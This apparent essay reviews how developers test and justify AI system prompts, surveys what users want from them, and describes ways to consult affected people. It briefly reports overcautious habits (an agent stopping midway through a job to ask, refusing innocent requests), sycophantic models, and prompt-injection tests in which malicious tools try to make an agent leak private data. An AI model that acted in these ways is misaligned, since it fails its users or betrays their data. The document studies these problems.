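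In *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, Willison (2026) interviewed Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar. Shihipar said that a designated owner has to approve changes to the system prompt. When Willison asked whether the team could be completely confident that an edit had improved the output, Wu replied, "We don't have complete confidence". She said that the team starts with outside evaluations it trusts and adds a larger set of its own. It is also building tests for habits that annoy users, such as telling them it is time to go to sleep, or stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue.

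Older models keep the full prompt, which makes sense if they still need its rules. Outsiders can't easily compare the long and short versions because Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompt. Willison told the team that he has to intercept it with a proxy, a program that sits between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers.

OpenAI reports figures for a similar change in its advice on prompting GPT-5.6, which Willison quotes. It says that leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of its internal coding-agent tests and reduced the amount of text processed by 41–66%. These figures are more informative than a report of no measurable loss, but outsiders can't check them because they come from unidentified internal runs.

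### Safety results with and without a prompt

Developers often publish the results of their safety tests in a model card or system card released with a new model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok was less likely to carry out the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a test for AI agents, with the system prompt than without it. Warning the model about jailbreaks, which are attempts to get it to break its rules, also greatly reduced the share of attacks that succeeded.

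xAI also reports that Grok resisted prompt injections when it had this protection. It used AgentDojo, a test in which malicious tools and users try to divert a model from the task in its system prompt towards something like sending out private data, as xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) explains.

xAI published these results within a few months of the July incident, and they are evidence that a prompt can make a model safer. But they concern harmful requests and attacks. A model could refuse every task in AgentHarm and still give slanted answers about politics because of another line in its prompt.

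Anthropic ran some of its tests on suicide and self-harm without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies, according to its account of how it protects users' wellbeing. This is a reasonable way to study the model, and the results are useful to companies that build on Claude with their own prompts. They are less useful for judging Claude's own app, where the model always has Anthropic's prompt. Running the same test conversations with and without the prompt would show whether it makes Claude's answers to a person in distress better or worse.

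### Kiro's experiments on its own developers

*Continuous Prompt Evaluation* describes a more complete procedure for testing the prompts of Kiro, Amazon's programming agent. It starts with complaints from the company's own developers. An LLM judge reads their conversations with Kiro and sorts the problems it finds. The team then looks for instructions that might be causing them. For instance, when developers kept complaining about unfinished tasks, the team found guidance that encouraged the agent to explain its plan instead of carrying it out.

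The team writes a change to the prompt and states in advance what the change should do and what it might break. It then tries the change on a separate group of internal developers. A fixed formula assigns each developer to a group based on their identity, so developers keep the same version of the prompt throughout an experiment, and what happens in their conversations can't affect which version they get.

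The judge applies the same criteria to every group. It counts explicit signs of dissatisfaction, such as a complaint or an abandoned conversation. It also checks the agent's behaviour against 15 standards, including whether the agent read the code before making claims about it. The team uses the results to decide whether to release the change, revise it or drop it.

In one round, Kiro screened 27 changes this way. It used the results from small groups only as hints about which changes might be harmful, and drew broader conclusions from larger groups and from a group that received the changes together. This was sensible because, with 27 small groups, a few would probably look unusually good or bad by luck.

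Kiro reports that its changes reduced behavioural problems by 32% in the command-line version of the product, but reduced explicit dissatisfaction by only 5%. Perhaps developers weren't bothered by much of what the judge counted as a problem, or perhaps they were bothered but didn't complain. The judge can't distinguish between the two because it counts dissatisfaction only when someone expresses it.

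The benefit also depended on the model. When Kiro repeated the test on a newer model, the same changes reduced behavioural problems by only 4%, which Kiro attributes to the newer model having fewer problems to begin with. The newer model also followed some instructions more literally, so guidance written for the old one did not always suit it. Kiro now retests its prompts with every new model.

Kiro gives no group sizes or margins of error, and doesn't report checking the judge's verdicts against human readers' verdicts. Its testers were employees who write software for a living and could probably tell when the agent had left a job unfinished. A beginner might not notice, and so wouldn't complain. Kiro is also closer to a deployer than to the model developers Neumann and colleagues had in mind. Even so, Kiro's report is a published example of a company comparing prompts in controlled groups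 before release.

### How far the claim holds

The table gives the four answers for each case. "None reported" means the company has not described a test of the prompt change itself.

| Prompt change | Test before release | Who noticed a problem | What the company published |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, edit against sycophancy, April 2025 | None reported | Users and staff, who noticed the trained fault | The fact that it made the edit |
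| Grok, May 2025 | None reported; the edit bypassed review | Users of X | An explanation, then its prompts |
| Grok, July 2025 | None reported | Users and xAI | An explanation and some of the prompts |
| Codex, goblin line, 2026 | None reported | Staff, who noticed the trained habit | The line and a way to remove it |
| Claude, creative-writing rule | None reported | Researchers comparing prompts | The wording |
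| Claude Code, brevity line, April 2026 | Several weeks of evaluations | Anthropic, while investigating complaints | The wording and the 3% drop |
| Claude Code, 80% cut, July 2026 | Coding evaluations | No problem reported | A one-line result and sample wording |
| Kiro, 27 changes | Controlled groups of employees | The LLM judge | The method and percentage changes |

Some of the changes marked "none reported" may have been tested without the company saying so. Anthropic spent weeks testing the brevity line, but described those tests only after the line had failed. If nobody had complained about Claude Code, the line would probably have looked untested to outsiders.

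The best evidence of unchecked edits is xAI's own statement that people changed Grok's prompt in February and May 2025 without confirmation or review. OpenAI can't have spent weeks testing its late-night edit to ChatGPT's prompt, but it might have had time to run the edit on a few hundred saved conversations. OpenAI hasn't said whether it did.

Neumann and colleagues are broadly right that developers rarely report systematic evaluations of their prompts, though xAI's model card was already a partial exception in 2025. Companies have published more since then, mostly about programming agents, perhaps because a computer can often check whether code works. They have published much less about the prompts of general chatbots, which people also consult about their health or relationships. Some governments now require vendors to disclose their prompts, but a prompt's wording doesn't show how it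 was tested.

The researchers also criticize companies for designing and changing prompts ad hoc. That criticism fits xAI in 2025 better than Anthropic in 2026. Claude Code's prompt has an owner and a growing set of tests, though outsiders mostly can't verify the results.

None of these companies describes asking the people an instruction would affect whether they wanted it before adding it to a prompt. Some have consulted the public about broader principles, and Anthropic tries new Claude Code features on its staff and some early customers. OpenAI collected ordinary users' reactions before releasing its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and those users liked the updated model, which was sycophantic.

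## What users want from system prompts, and whose preferences they carry

AI companies don't describe asking users what a system prompt should contain. Neumann and colleagues did ask, in a survey of 109 users. The survey gives a fair idea of what users say they want, but it can't show whether existing prompts reflect their creators' preferences rather than users'.

### Who took part and what they read

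The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They had to be over 18, fluent in English and already users of conversational AI. Participants earned the equivalent of £12.60 an hour for a survey that took about 40 minutes in a trial run. Of the 110 people who finished it, the researchers excluded one who answered entirely in French.

The remaining 109 participants came from 19 countries, but more than half were from the UK or the US. South Africa, Poland, Italy and Canada each had between five and nine participants, and the other 13 countries each had one to three. Two-thirds of the participants had a university degree, and 44% used AI at least once a day.

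The survey had seven stages. After a short introduction, 43% of participants said they had already known that system prompts exist, 45% said they had suspected it, and 12% said they had been unaware. Participants then read about the seven topics that prompts cover, and divided 100 points among ten possible benefits of prompts and another 100 among ten possible risks.

In the third stage, each person considered three randomly assigned topics, so about 47 people answered for each one. They picked the values that mattered most for the topic, up to five from a list of thirteen that included privacy and courtesy. They also read four or five excerpts from real prompts, rated how comfortable they would be with an AI that had such instructions, and divided points among seven benefits and seven risks. The remaining stages covered how important the thirteen values were for prompts in general, as well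 as transparency, control, and the participants' backgrounds. Participants never compared answers that a model had given under different prompts.

The choice of excerpts matters because participants were partly reacting to those particular sentences. The researchers used software to cluster similar sentences within each topic, sorted the clusters into a few approaches and took one example of each approach. On safety and compliance, participants read instructions to protect personal data and to avoid giving medical, financial or legal advice. On the AI's role and identity, they read that the model was a helpful assistant, and also that its job was to explain what women mean by certain phrases. Another excerpt told a health assistant to be funny whenever someone asked who it was, and not to mention that it had to be funny.

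Participants were most comfortable with safety and compliance, which scored 1.76 on a scale from 1 (very comfortable) to 5 (very uncomfortable), and least comfortable with role and identity, at 2.39. Every category scored on the comfortable side of the midpoint. The difference may be because people dislike giving an AI a persona, or only because they disliked some of these personas. One participant found it weird that the AI "is treated like a role player", which fits either explanation.

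### Privacy, and bias on both sides

The paper's summary lists privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability as the top values, each chosen by more than half of participants across the topics. Its detailed results instead list freedom from bias, trust and privacy. Privacy and freedom from bias appear in both lists, so they are the safest findings to rely on. Over 80% of the people who considered response quality chose freedom from bias, as did over 80% of those who considered values and principles.

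When participants rated the thirteen values for prompts in general, privacy averaged 4.72 out of 5. Environmental sustainability and identity came last, but every value averaged more than 3, or "moderately important". A prompt's author can't learn much about trade-offs from ratings like these, because nobody had to give up any privacy to get more courtesy. Asking people to pick five values is a better test because they have to leave some out.

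Across the seven topics, participants gave more points to reduced bias than to any other potential benefit of system prompts (16.4 on average), and more to increased bias than to any other risk (19.7). A single instruction could have both effects. An instruction to present both sides of political disputes may make answers fairer, but someone has to decide which disputes have two sides, and that decision may itself be biased.

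The survey's design may have increased concern about bias. Before respondents allocated points, the researchers illustrated the topic of values and principles with Grok's line encouraging politically incorrect claims. Someone who had just read that line could easily rank bias as the top risk. A line about respecting privacy might have led to a different result.

### How much transparency and control

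Several of the paper's headline percentages are easy to misread.

| Headline figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 98% saw benefits and 84% saw risks | People who saw any benefit or any risk at all, although the paper's summary attaches the figures to particular ones |
| 89% want some transparency | 74 people who said yes and 23 who said that it depends |
| 27% want the full prompt | A share of 333 choices about eight different moments, not a share of people |
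| 79% want some control | 86 people, eight of whom were unsure what kind |
| 8% want unrestricted editing | Nine people, on a question that allowed one answer each |

People who said that transparency depends on the situation often mentioned sensitive tasks, such as legal, medical or financial guidance. Others wanted to see the prompt when the AI had refused an innocent request. Of the 53 people who wanted prompt information in their settings, 47% chose the complete text, but a summary was more popular for the start of a new chat. So a company that publishes its full prompt on a page users don't see meets only part of this demand.

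More than half of the participants saw no personal reason to keep prompts hidden. Yet 73% agreed that publishing them could create security risks, and 57% that it could help people misuse the system. These participants were apparently willing to accept some risk to see the instructions, though the survey didn't measure how much.

On control, the total falls from 79% to 72% without the eight people who were unsure. The most popular choice, with 22 people, was to set preferences without writing the prompt itself. Another 16 wanted to choose between ready-made options, and 15 wanted the prompt to adapt automatically. One participant did not want to "act as a developer for the AI" and doubted they could predict what their changes would do. Each person could pick only one answer, so the other 100 would not necessarily object to an editing option.

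Neumann and colleagues cite research showing that most users never change a system's defaults, so even with better settings, whatever the developer writes would still apply to most people. They also warn that a company could use customisation to shift responsibility for harm onto its users.

The researchers acknowledge that their English-speaking sample may not represent people outside Western countries, and that they measured stated preferences, not behaviour. The sample is also small. If it were random, the margin of error would be about six percentage points for the 89% figure and as much as 14 for a single topic. A paid online panel isn't a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger. Most of these users probably do want to see at least some of the prompt, but a difference of a few points between two values means little.

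### One word for several wishes

People may also agree on a value without agreeing on what a prompt should say. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analysed 1,500 free-text answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, but most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. These people were describing AI systems in general, not system prompts, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from Neumann's survey. Still, the contrast suggests that Neumann's participants agreed so strongly partly because they were given a list.

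Even users who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinions, and some wanted the AI to include unpopular views. A prompt that tells a model to follow expert consensus might please those who wanted expert opinions and annoy those who wanted unpopular views.

"Freedom from bias" is probably even harder to turn into an instruction. People would disagree about whether xAI's instruction to Grok about biased media viewpoints corrects bias or introduces it. Neumann and colleagues make a similar point about words such as "fair" and "neutral", and conclude that auditors have to test a prompt's effects as well as read it.

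Respondents in the larger study also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do on request. Developers can easily write that distinction into a prompt, for example by telling a medical chatbot to leave out survival statistics unless the patient asks for them. Researchers will miss it if they only ask people which values matter.

### The source for the claim about creators

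Neumann and colleagues support their claim that prompts reflect their creators' preferences by citing a study of political opinions in language models. They cite the version that *npj Artificial Intelligence* published in 2026.

*Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on 3,991 political figures. The researchers asked each model to describe a person, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the six official UN languages it supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They meant this to resemble ordinary use more closely than a political questionnaire does. They also tagged each figure with political positions, such as support for the European Union, and averaged the scores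 for each of the 61 tags.

The answers differed by language and by the region where the model's developer was based. American models' answers in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models' answers in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Answers also differed between models from the same country. Those from Google's Gemini were more favourable to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and those from xAI's Grok to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority.

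This is good evidence that models from different companies describe the same people differently, although each model graded its own writing. It doesn't show whether system prompts contribute to those differences, because Buyl and colleagues did not compare a model's answers with and without one. Training could produce the same pattern without a system prompt. They mention system prompts only as one of many design choices that might matter, alongside training data and human feedback. They write that they "did not aim to identify the causes" of the differences, because most companies disclose too little about how they build their models.

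They also didn't measure what the creators believe. A company's country and reputation serve as proxies for its staff's opinions, and the results don't always match what the reputation suggests. In English, Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came out closer to xAI's than to Google's. Without a survey of the people who built these models, nobody can tell whether that result reflects their views.

So the source's measurement is sound, but it doesn't measure what Neumann and colleagues cite it for. Their claim about prompts rests on argument, though a reasonable one, since whoever writes the instructions decides what goes in them. The clearest example supporting it is the line that shielded Musk and Trump from accusations of misinformation in Grok's answers. The line protected the company's owner, and it is hard to imagine users asking for it. But this is a single example from one company, which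 soon removed the line.

### What the wording of prompts can show

*Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026) examined 407 leaked or reconstructed prompts from 62 vendors and found that most of the text covers operational details, such as how the system should work, and much less of it concerns values or refusals. A comparison with matching prompts that vendors had published themselves supported this finding, which is evidence against assuming that a leaked prompt reveals what its writers believe.

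A system prompt can carry preferences even if little of its text expresses them, because a few words can matter more than several pages. The instruction about Musk and Trump, for example, would have taken up a tiny fraction of Grok's prompt. Operational instructions can also reflect a choice about values. If a news chatbot's prompt specifies which websites to search first, it affects what readers learn about an election, even without mentioning politics.

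A sentence in a prompt also doesn't show why somebody put it there. OpenAI added its line about goblins to correct for a fault in training. A lawyer may have insisted on a line that the engineers dislike, and a shop's instruction not to mention competitors may serve its commercial interests even if its staff, as customers, would prefer to hear about them. Each of these lines reflects a decision by the prompt's creators, but reflects their values only loosely.

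### What a direct test would need

A direct test would need a prompt that a company uses and permission to run the model with and without it. Researchers would ask the people who wrote and approved the prompt how the chatbot should behave, with specific questions, such as whether it should write graphic violence in a crime novel. They would ask a representative sample of the public the same questions. People would then rate the chatbot's real answers without knowing which prompt had produced them.

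*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) offers a method for part of the scoring. It compares the opinions of people in Europe with the answers of ten models. For each question, it takes each model's most frequent answer over repeated calls and scores its agreement with a person's answer. Averaging over all the questions gives an alignment score between 0 and 1 for each pair of person and model. The study then averages these scores within social groups to find which groups the models agree with more or less than with the population as a whole.

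To apply this to a system prompt, researchers could calculate the scores twice, once with the prompt and once without. The quantity of interest would be

(authors' score with the prompt − authors' score without it) − (public's score with the prompt − public's score without it).

Suppose that a model without its system prompt scores 0.60 with both the prompt's authors and the public, and that adding the prompt raises the score to 0.72 with the authors and 0.63 with the public. The prompt has moved the answers 0.12 towards the authors and 0.03 towards the public, a difference of 0.09 in the authors' favour. If both scores had risen to 0.72, the prompt would reflect both groups' preferences equally well, and there would be little reason to criticise it for reflecting its authors' preferences.

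Such a test would have its own problems. A prompt may have only a few authors, so one person's unusual opinions could shift their average a lot. Employees who know the purpose of the test might give the answers their employer would like. The result would also depend on the questions, because a prompt that is neutral on immigration may still favour the company's own products. An average for the whole public can hide a change that suits one group but not another, so the group scores would be useful.

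Outsiders can't easily use published documents in place of a survey of the people who write system prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) reviewed what companies disclose about the values and human feedback they use in training, and found no published preference data for OpenAI's GPT models. Anthropic has published broad aims, such as being helpful, honest and harmless, but aims like these are too general to predict whether somebody would want a chatbot to keep its answers under 40 words.

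Researchers could also use ratings of answers to compare prompts written by different groups, which Neumann's survey did not attempt. For example, a pharmacy chain could ask its developers, its pharmacists and a group of customers to write a prompt each, run the same 200 questions under all three, and have other customers rate the replies. If they rated the replies under the developers' prompt as highly as those under the other two, it would matter less that developers wrote it. None of the studies described here made this comparison or measured the preferences of a deployed prompt's authors, so they did not test the claim about creators.

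### Why a popular prompt may still be the wrong one

Even a perfect survey about the text of a prompt might not predict how satisfied people would be with the answers. In *Neural Transparency* (Karny, 2025), people wrote system prompts for their own chatbots and predicted how those chatbots would behave. The researchers used pairs of prompts that produce opposite behaviour, such as empathy and its absence, to find the pattern of activity inside the model that goes with each trait. They then compared people's expectations with the patterns their own prompts produced. Participants misjudged 11 of the 15 traits the researchers could analyse.

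The comparison used activity inside the model rather than ratings of finished conversations, so it doesn't prove that the participants would have been surprised by the answers. But if people can misjudge the effect of a prompt they wrote themselves, Neumann's participants could easily have misjudged the effect of a single sentence from somebody else's. Developers can misjudge their prompts too. The preferences they write into a prompt may never reach the user, because the model doesn't follow the instruction or responds to it in an unexpected way.

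Asking people to rate answers avoids this problem, but what someone enjoys in a short trial may not be what they would choose after seeing the consequences, as with the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

A prompt also affects people other than users. When a recruiter asks a chatbot about a job applicant, the applicant has a strong interest in whether the prompt tells the model to repeat unverified accusations, but a user survey would not include her. Neumann and colleagues name deployers, regulators, subject experts and affected communities among those with a legitimate interest, and say future research should study them. Their participants gave little weight to some of these interests. They worried least about legal liability and damage to a company's brand, and one said that any problem transparency caused for the company was "no concern of mine".

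Some rules shouldn't depend on what most users want. Most users of a house-hunting chatbot might like it to sort neighbourhoods by residents' ethnicity, but that could break discrimination law and would harm people who were outvoted or never asked. An instruction to offer crisis support when someone mentions suicide may irritate many users who don't need it, but it exists for the few who do. In such cases, a deployer can reasonably ask users how the chatbot should word its refusal or offer of help, without letting them decide whether the rule exists.

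## How to involve users and other affected people in writing a prompt

Researchers and AI companies have asked users, experts and members of the public to help write rules for AI systems. Most of these projects changed something other than a live system prompt, so they offer only indirect evidence on how to write one.

The most direct evidence comes from Discord, a chat platform where communities run their own servers. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) gave members of six servers a tool for writing and changing the prompts of a bot that was live in their community. In *PolicyPad* (Feng, Kuo and colleagues, 2025), experts in mental health and law drafted rules together and tried them out as the system prompt of a test model, not a live product.

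The AI companies' projects used public input to write or revise documents other than prompts. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey that led to changes in the Model Spec, a published specification. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a joint project of Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which turned public votes into a "constitution", a list of principles, and trained a model on it.

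No single project followed every step below, but a deployer could borrow from each. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example wants to replace its chatbot's 40-word limit.

### List who is affected

The chain would start by listing everyone the answers might affect: customers who use the chatbot, customers who have given up on it, carers who collect other people's medicines, and pharmacists who answer the phone. For each group, it would note what could go wrong and whether its members could tell. Customers can judge whether an answer is clear, but a pharmacist has to check it for missing warnings.

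Prompt writers can easily miss a group of affected people. Kuo and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, where experienced editors built bots to undo vandalism. The bots also discouraged newcomers, whom Wikipedia was trying to keep.

None of the four projects describes making such a list. A smaller project, *Bridging the Cognitive Gap* (2026), came closer. The researchers interviewed two board members and three residents of a community of older adults before designing a chatbot and its instructions for the community. Then 35 residents tried the chatbot in a 90-minute workshop, and the researchers used surveys and observation to decide what to improve next. They didn't interview relatives, whom residents might well ask for help when the chatbot fails.

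### Recruit beyond current users

Current users are the easiest people to reach, but they don't include anyone who tried the product and left. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI, because a trial without that filter had produced poor data. That was practical, but it left out people AI may affect even if they never choose to use it. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their own language.

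The Discord study was much narrower. Its 31 participants were active members or administrators of servers with 594 members in total. On the largest server, six people designed a bot for 429 members. Participants gave an average rating of 6.1 out of 7 when asked whether the bot reflected their community's needs and culture. But they had designed the bot themselves, and Kuo and colleagues don't report asking the other members.

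The pharmacy chain could recruit at the counter and by phone, and pay people for their time. It should also recruit extra people from small groups with a lot at stake. If 3% of customers take blood thinners, a random sample of 100 would include only about three of them.

### Ask about conversations as well as values

People can agree on a value such as fairness and still want different instructions, so participants need to react to actual replies. In OpenAI's survey, each person read between five and 20 prompts, ranked four possible replies to each and explained the ranking, without having to read the Model Spec. A reasoning model then ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, and its rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI notes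 that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it applied the document, so the 80% may overstate how well the text matches people's views.

Example conversations also help experts be specific. Before building their tool, Feng and colleagues observed 19 workshops over 15 weeks in which nine mental health experts wrote rules for OpenAI. The discussions became richer once the experts could look at conversations. After reading one in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, an expert said the model should ask how severe the thoughts were and how long they had lasted. Another suggested asking the user to rate how safe they felt from zero to ten.

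Ordinary conversations may only confirm that a prompt works, so choosing which ones to show people takes some care. The Discord tool uses a language model to find phrases in a prompt that are ambiguous, too narrow or likely to have unwanted effects on the community. It then writes messages that expose the problem and shows how the bot would reply. Kuo and colleagues had 90 people compare five of these cases with five ordinary ones, without knowing which were which. Most found that the tool's cases revealed more ways to improve the prompt, although the average scores for individual cases were only slightly higher.

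On the Discord servers, 59% of edits addressed a specific case and 37% a general concern. The tool probably encouraged edits about specific cases, since users had to vote on at least one case before they could save an edit.

Asking people about their values is still useful, because their answers may conflict with their reactions to conversations. Kuo and colleagues compare their approach to reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's method of revising general principles and judgements about cases until they are consistent. A pharmacy customer might say she wants short answers, then prefer the longer reply about ibuprofen and blood thinners. When somebody points this out, she may settle on "short, unless there is a risk", which is a better instruction than either of her first answers.

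### Turn judgements into instructions that somebody can check

In the Discord tool, every task has a trigger and an action. Participants on an indie band's server wrote a task for when someone asks about buying merchandise: the bot lists what is for sale and links to the band's website. *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI* (2026) used a similar template in a workshop on redesigning a learning tool. Participants filled in what a learner is doing, what feedback the system should give, in what form, and under which policy and values.

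An instruction is easier to check when it is written alongside the user's concern and a criterion for judging answers. Suppose a customer of a pharmacy chain says, "I don't want to have to guess whether something is dangerous." The chain could write the instruction "When a customer asks about combining medicines, list the symptoms that need urgent help." A matching criterion, which a pharmacist can mark yes or no, is that any answer about taking ibuprofen with a blood thinner must mention signs of bleeding.

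Turning people's statements into instructions always risks changing what they meant. Participants in Huang and colleagues' study submitted 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and demands that training on principles couldn't meet. The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became an instruction to choose the most respectful response, which is faithful to the original but just as vague.

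OpenAI tried two ways of turning rankings into proposed changes, one led by a researcher and the other automated. For one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with the participants. The pharmacy chain could easily run such a check by showing each customer the instruction based on her comment and asking whether it was what she meant.

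People may also accept a machine's wording too readily. In Feng and colleagues' main study, 22 experts worked in eight groups, and each group used both the full tool and a simpler one. When experts edited a model's reply in the full tool, the tool suggested a rule that would produce similar replies, and the experts accepted every suggestion. The researchers judged 40 of the rules written with the full tool to be new compared with published ones such as the Model Spec, but only 10 of those written with the simpler tool. Some of that novelty may have come from the suggestions. Other experts found the two sets of rules equally important and agreed with them equally, so the novelty didn't make the rules noticeably better.

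### Compare rival prompts blind

Participants should then compare the same model's answers to the same questions under the old and new prompts. The answers should be unlabelled and in random order, because people who helped write a prompt may otherwise favour it. Including judges who had no part in the writing also helps.

None of these projects did this with rival prompts. The Discord study ran its blind comparison on sets of test cases, and Feng and colleagues had groups rate each other's written rules instead of the resulting answers.

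In the closest comparison, which tested training rather than prompts, Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written from the public's statements and one that Anthropic already used. Human raters talked to two models at once and chose the reply they preferred, making 500 comparisons for each pair. The ratings showed little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness, but the model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. However, *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had measured how closely such a model follows any specific principle in its constitution.

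The pharmacy chain could run this kind of comparison far more cheaply, since swapping one prompt for another requires no training.

### Record who disagreed

On Discord, participants gave each test reply a thumbs up or down, and the tool showed how many replies had majority approval, majority disapproval or a tie. A split vote often started a discussion. Members of one server disagreed about a task that referred to religion, then agreed to use it after the test replies showed the bot handling the subject appropriately. On another server, members hesitated to approve a "gaslighting" bot after seeing its replies dismiss people's feelings.

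People are less open about disagreement when they meet. Feng and colleagues noticed that their experts rarely challenged one another, perhaps out of politeness. Yet the experts disagreed about whether a model should act like a therapist and whether it should suggest what someone with a legal problem should do. A private vote before any discussion would make such differences easier to see.

The chain should keep each group's votes and the minority's reasons, so that whoever edits the prompt next year knows which customers an instruction was meant to protect. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research, but it published the data so that others could study those disagreements.

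### When two groups want different prompts

Suppose 360 of the chain's customers compare prompt A, which keeps every answer short, with prompt B, which adds reasons and warnings. Of the 300 who take fewer than five medicines, 70% prefer A. Of the 60 who take five or more, only 25% do. A therefore gets 210 + 15 = 225 votes, or 62.5% of the total.

| Rule | Result | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | A wins | Three-quarters of the smaller group preferred B |
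| At least 50% support in each group | Neither prompt passes | The chain has to write a third prompt |
| At least 30% support in each group | B wins | Most customers preferred A |
| A user setting, with A as the default | Everyone can have the prompt they prefer | Many people won't change the setting |

The chain should therefore choose the minimum for each group before it sees the votes. Otherwise it could pick whichever figure favours the prompt it already likes.

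Huang and colleagues used a different rule, called group-aware consensus. For each statement, they estimated the share of each group that agreed with it, then multiplied the shares together. Applied to the pharmacy's votes, the formula gives

A: 0.70 × 0.25 = 0.175

B: 0.30 × 0.75 = 0.225.

B scores slightly higher because both groups count equally, even though one is five times larger. Both scores are far below 0.723, the lowest that Huang and colleagues accepted for their constitution.

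*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this constitution was a kind of majority rule, because principles that most participants chose would govern everyone. The objection is only partly right. The score multiplies the estimated shares of two groups that agree with a statement, and since neither share can exceed 1, a score of 0.723 requires at least 72% agreement in each group. But the software formed the groups from people's voting patterns. If customers with poor eyesight were spread across both groups, a statement could pass even if they all rejected it. The formula also becomes stricter as the number of groups grows, because 80% agreement in every group gives a score of 0.64 with two groups but 0.41 with four.

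The formula was designed for statements that people can accept or reject one by one, but the pharmacy made its customers choose between two prompts. The pharmacy may do better to ask whether each prompt is acceptable. A third prompt could tell the model to keep answers short but always list danger signs when someone asks about combining medicines. If 90% of each group found that prompt acceptable, it would score 0.81, even if few people ranked it first.

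A user setting avoids some of these conflicts, but the default still matters. In the example, 135 customers prefer B. If A is the default and a fifth of them switch, 108 will be left with a prompt they didn't want. The chain could reduce that number by asking people to choose the first time they use the chatbot. Settings are better suited to matters such as length and tone than to rules that protect other people.

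Votes also don't show how much is at stake for each voter. Some people who chose A may only have wanted to save a few seconds, while some who chose B may need the warnings to stay safe. The chain should therefore include essential warnings in every version and let customers vote on the rest.

Individual settings are less useful when one prompt guides decisions about everybody. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that citizens might one day vote on parts of the prompt that steers a government's AI agents. She warns that this could make official decisions too uniform, so that the whole system is prone to the same failure. Her proposal is speculative, and she reports no trial of it.

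### Objections to consulting people

Consultation takes time and money. Feng and colleagues paid 22 experts $150 each for a 90-minute session, and Kuo and colleagues paid 31 Discord users $100 each for five days, so each study paid participants a little over $3,000 in total, not counting staff time. A large company can afford that, but the delay may be a bigger problem. A 15-week series of workshops is too slow when a chatbot is posting hateful messages.

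A company can make an emergency edit first and consult people afterwards, and many small edits need no consultation. The company can also reuse what people have already said. The Discord tool reruns every case saved for a proposal each time somebody edits the proposal, so earlier votes help catch new faults without another meeting. Those votes will eventually go out of date because a community's preferences change.

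Panels are also often unrepresentative. All but two of Feng and colleagues' 22 experts were based in the US, and OpenAI acknowledges that requiring English skewed its sample. An unrepresentative panel will probably still notice things that a few developers would miss. For example, one customer on blood thinners can point out a missing warning, however unusual she is. But to claim that most customers prefer prompt A, the chain would need a representative sample, and even then a result from 60 people could be off by about 13 percentage points.

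Another worry is that ordinary people can't foresee what an instruction will do, but experts can't always do so either. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (2024) quotes a psychologist in OpenAI's workshops who said that a rule that seems good "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize". The experts in those workshops couldn't check for such consequences because they had no model that followed their rules. Showing people the replies an instruction produces helps a lot, as the hesitation over the gaslighting bot suggests.

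Involving users won't reveal every problem. The Discord bot answered one message at a time, so its test cases couldn't show how a long conversation might go wrong. OpenAI's participants judged single replies and weren't asked to consider wider risks, such as the use of a permissive rule for political persuasion on a huge scale. Specialists need to look for such effects, and a company can reasonably overrule a popular choice on safety grounds if it explains why.

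Finally, a company may consult people and then do what it had already planned. OpenAI reviewed its survey's proposals internally, and participants had no vote on which ones it adopted. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company clarified its guidance on political content but declined or deferred changes on tailored political content and erotica. OpenAI also says that public input is less likely to change a rule the higher that rule ranks in the instruction hierarchy. There may be good reasons for these limits on public input.

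The Discord users could vote on changes, and by default a change needed three votes in favour before anyone could make it live. The six groups put 69 tasks into use in five days, though the study required only 18. Administrators still decided who could use the tool, and Kuo and colleagues accept that software can't remove inequalities of power within a community.

A pharmacy that consults its customers about a system prompt can announce beforehand which parts are open to change, then publish its reasons for each proposal it rejects. It can't let customers vote medical instructions into the prompt.

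## How to measure what a change in a prompt does

A team can measure the effect of a prompt change by running the old and new prompts on the same questions, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the pharmacy chain has settled on the compromise prompt, which requires short answers, plus a list of danger signs whenever a customer asks about combining medicines. The chain wants to know whether the new prompt works better than the old 40-word limit, and whether it makes anything worse.

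### Keep everything else the same

The chain should run both prompts with the same dated model version, tools and settings. If the chatbot looks things up, the team should save the retrieved pages and use them with both prompts. Otherwise the team won't know whether the prompt, the retrieval or the model caused a bad answer, a problem that van der Maden and colleagues described.

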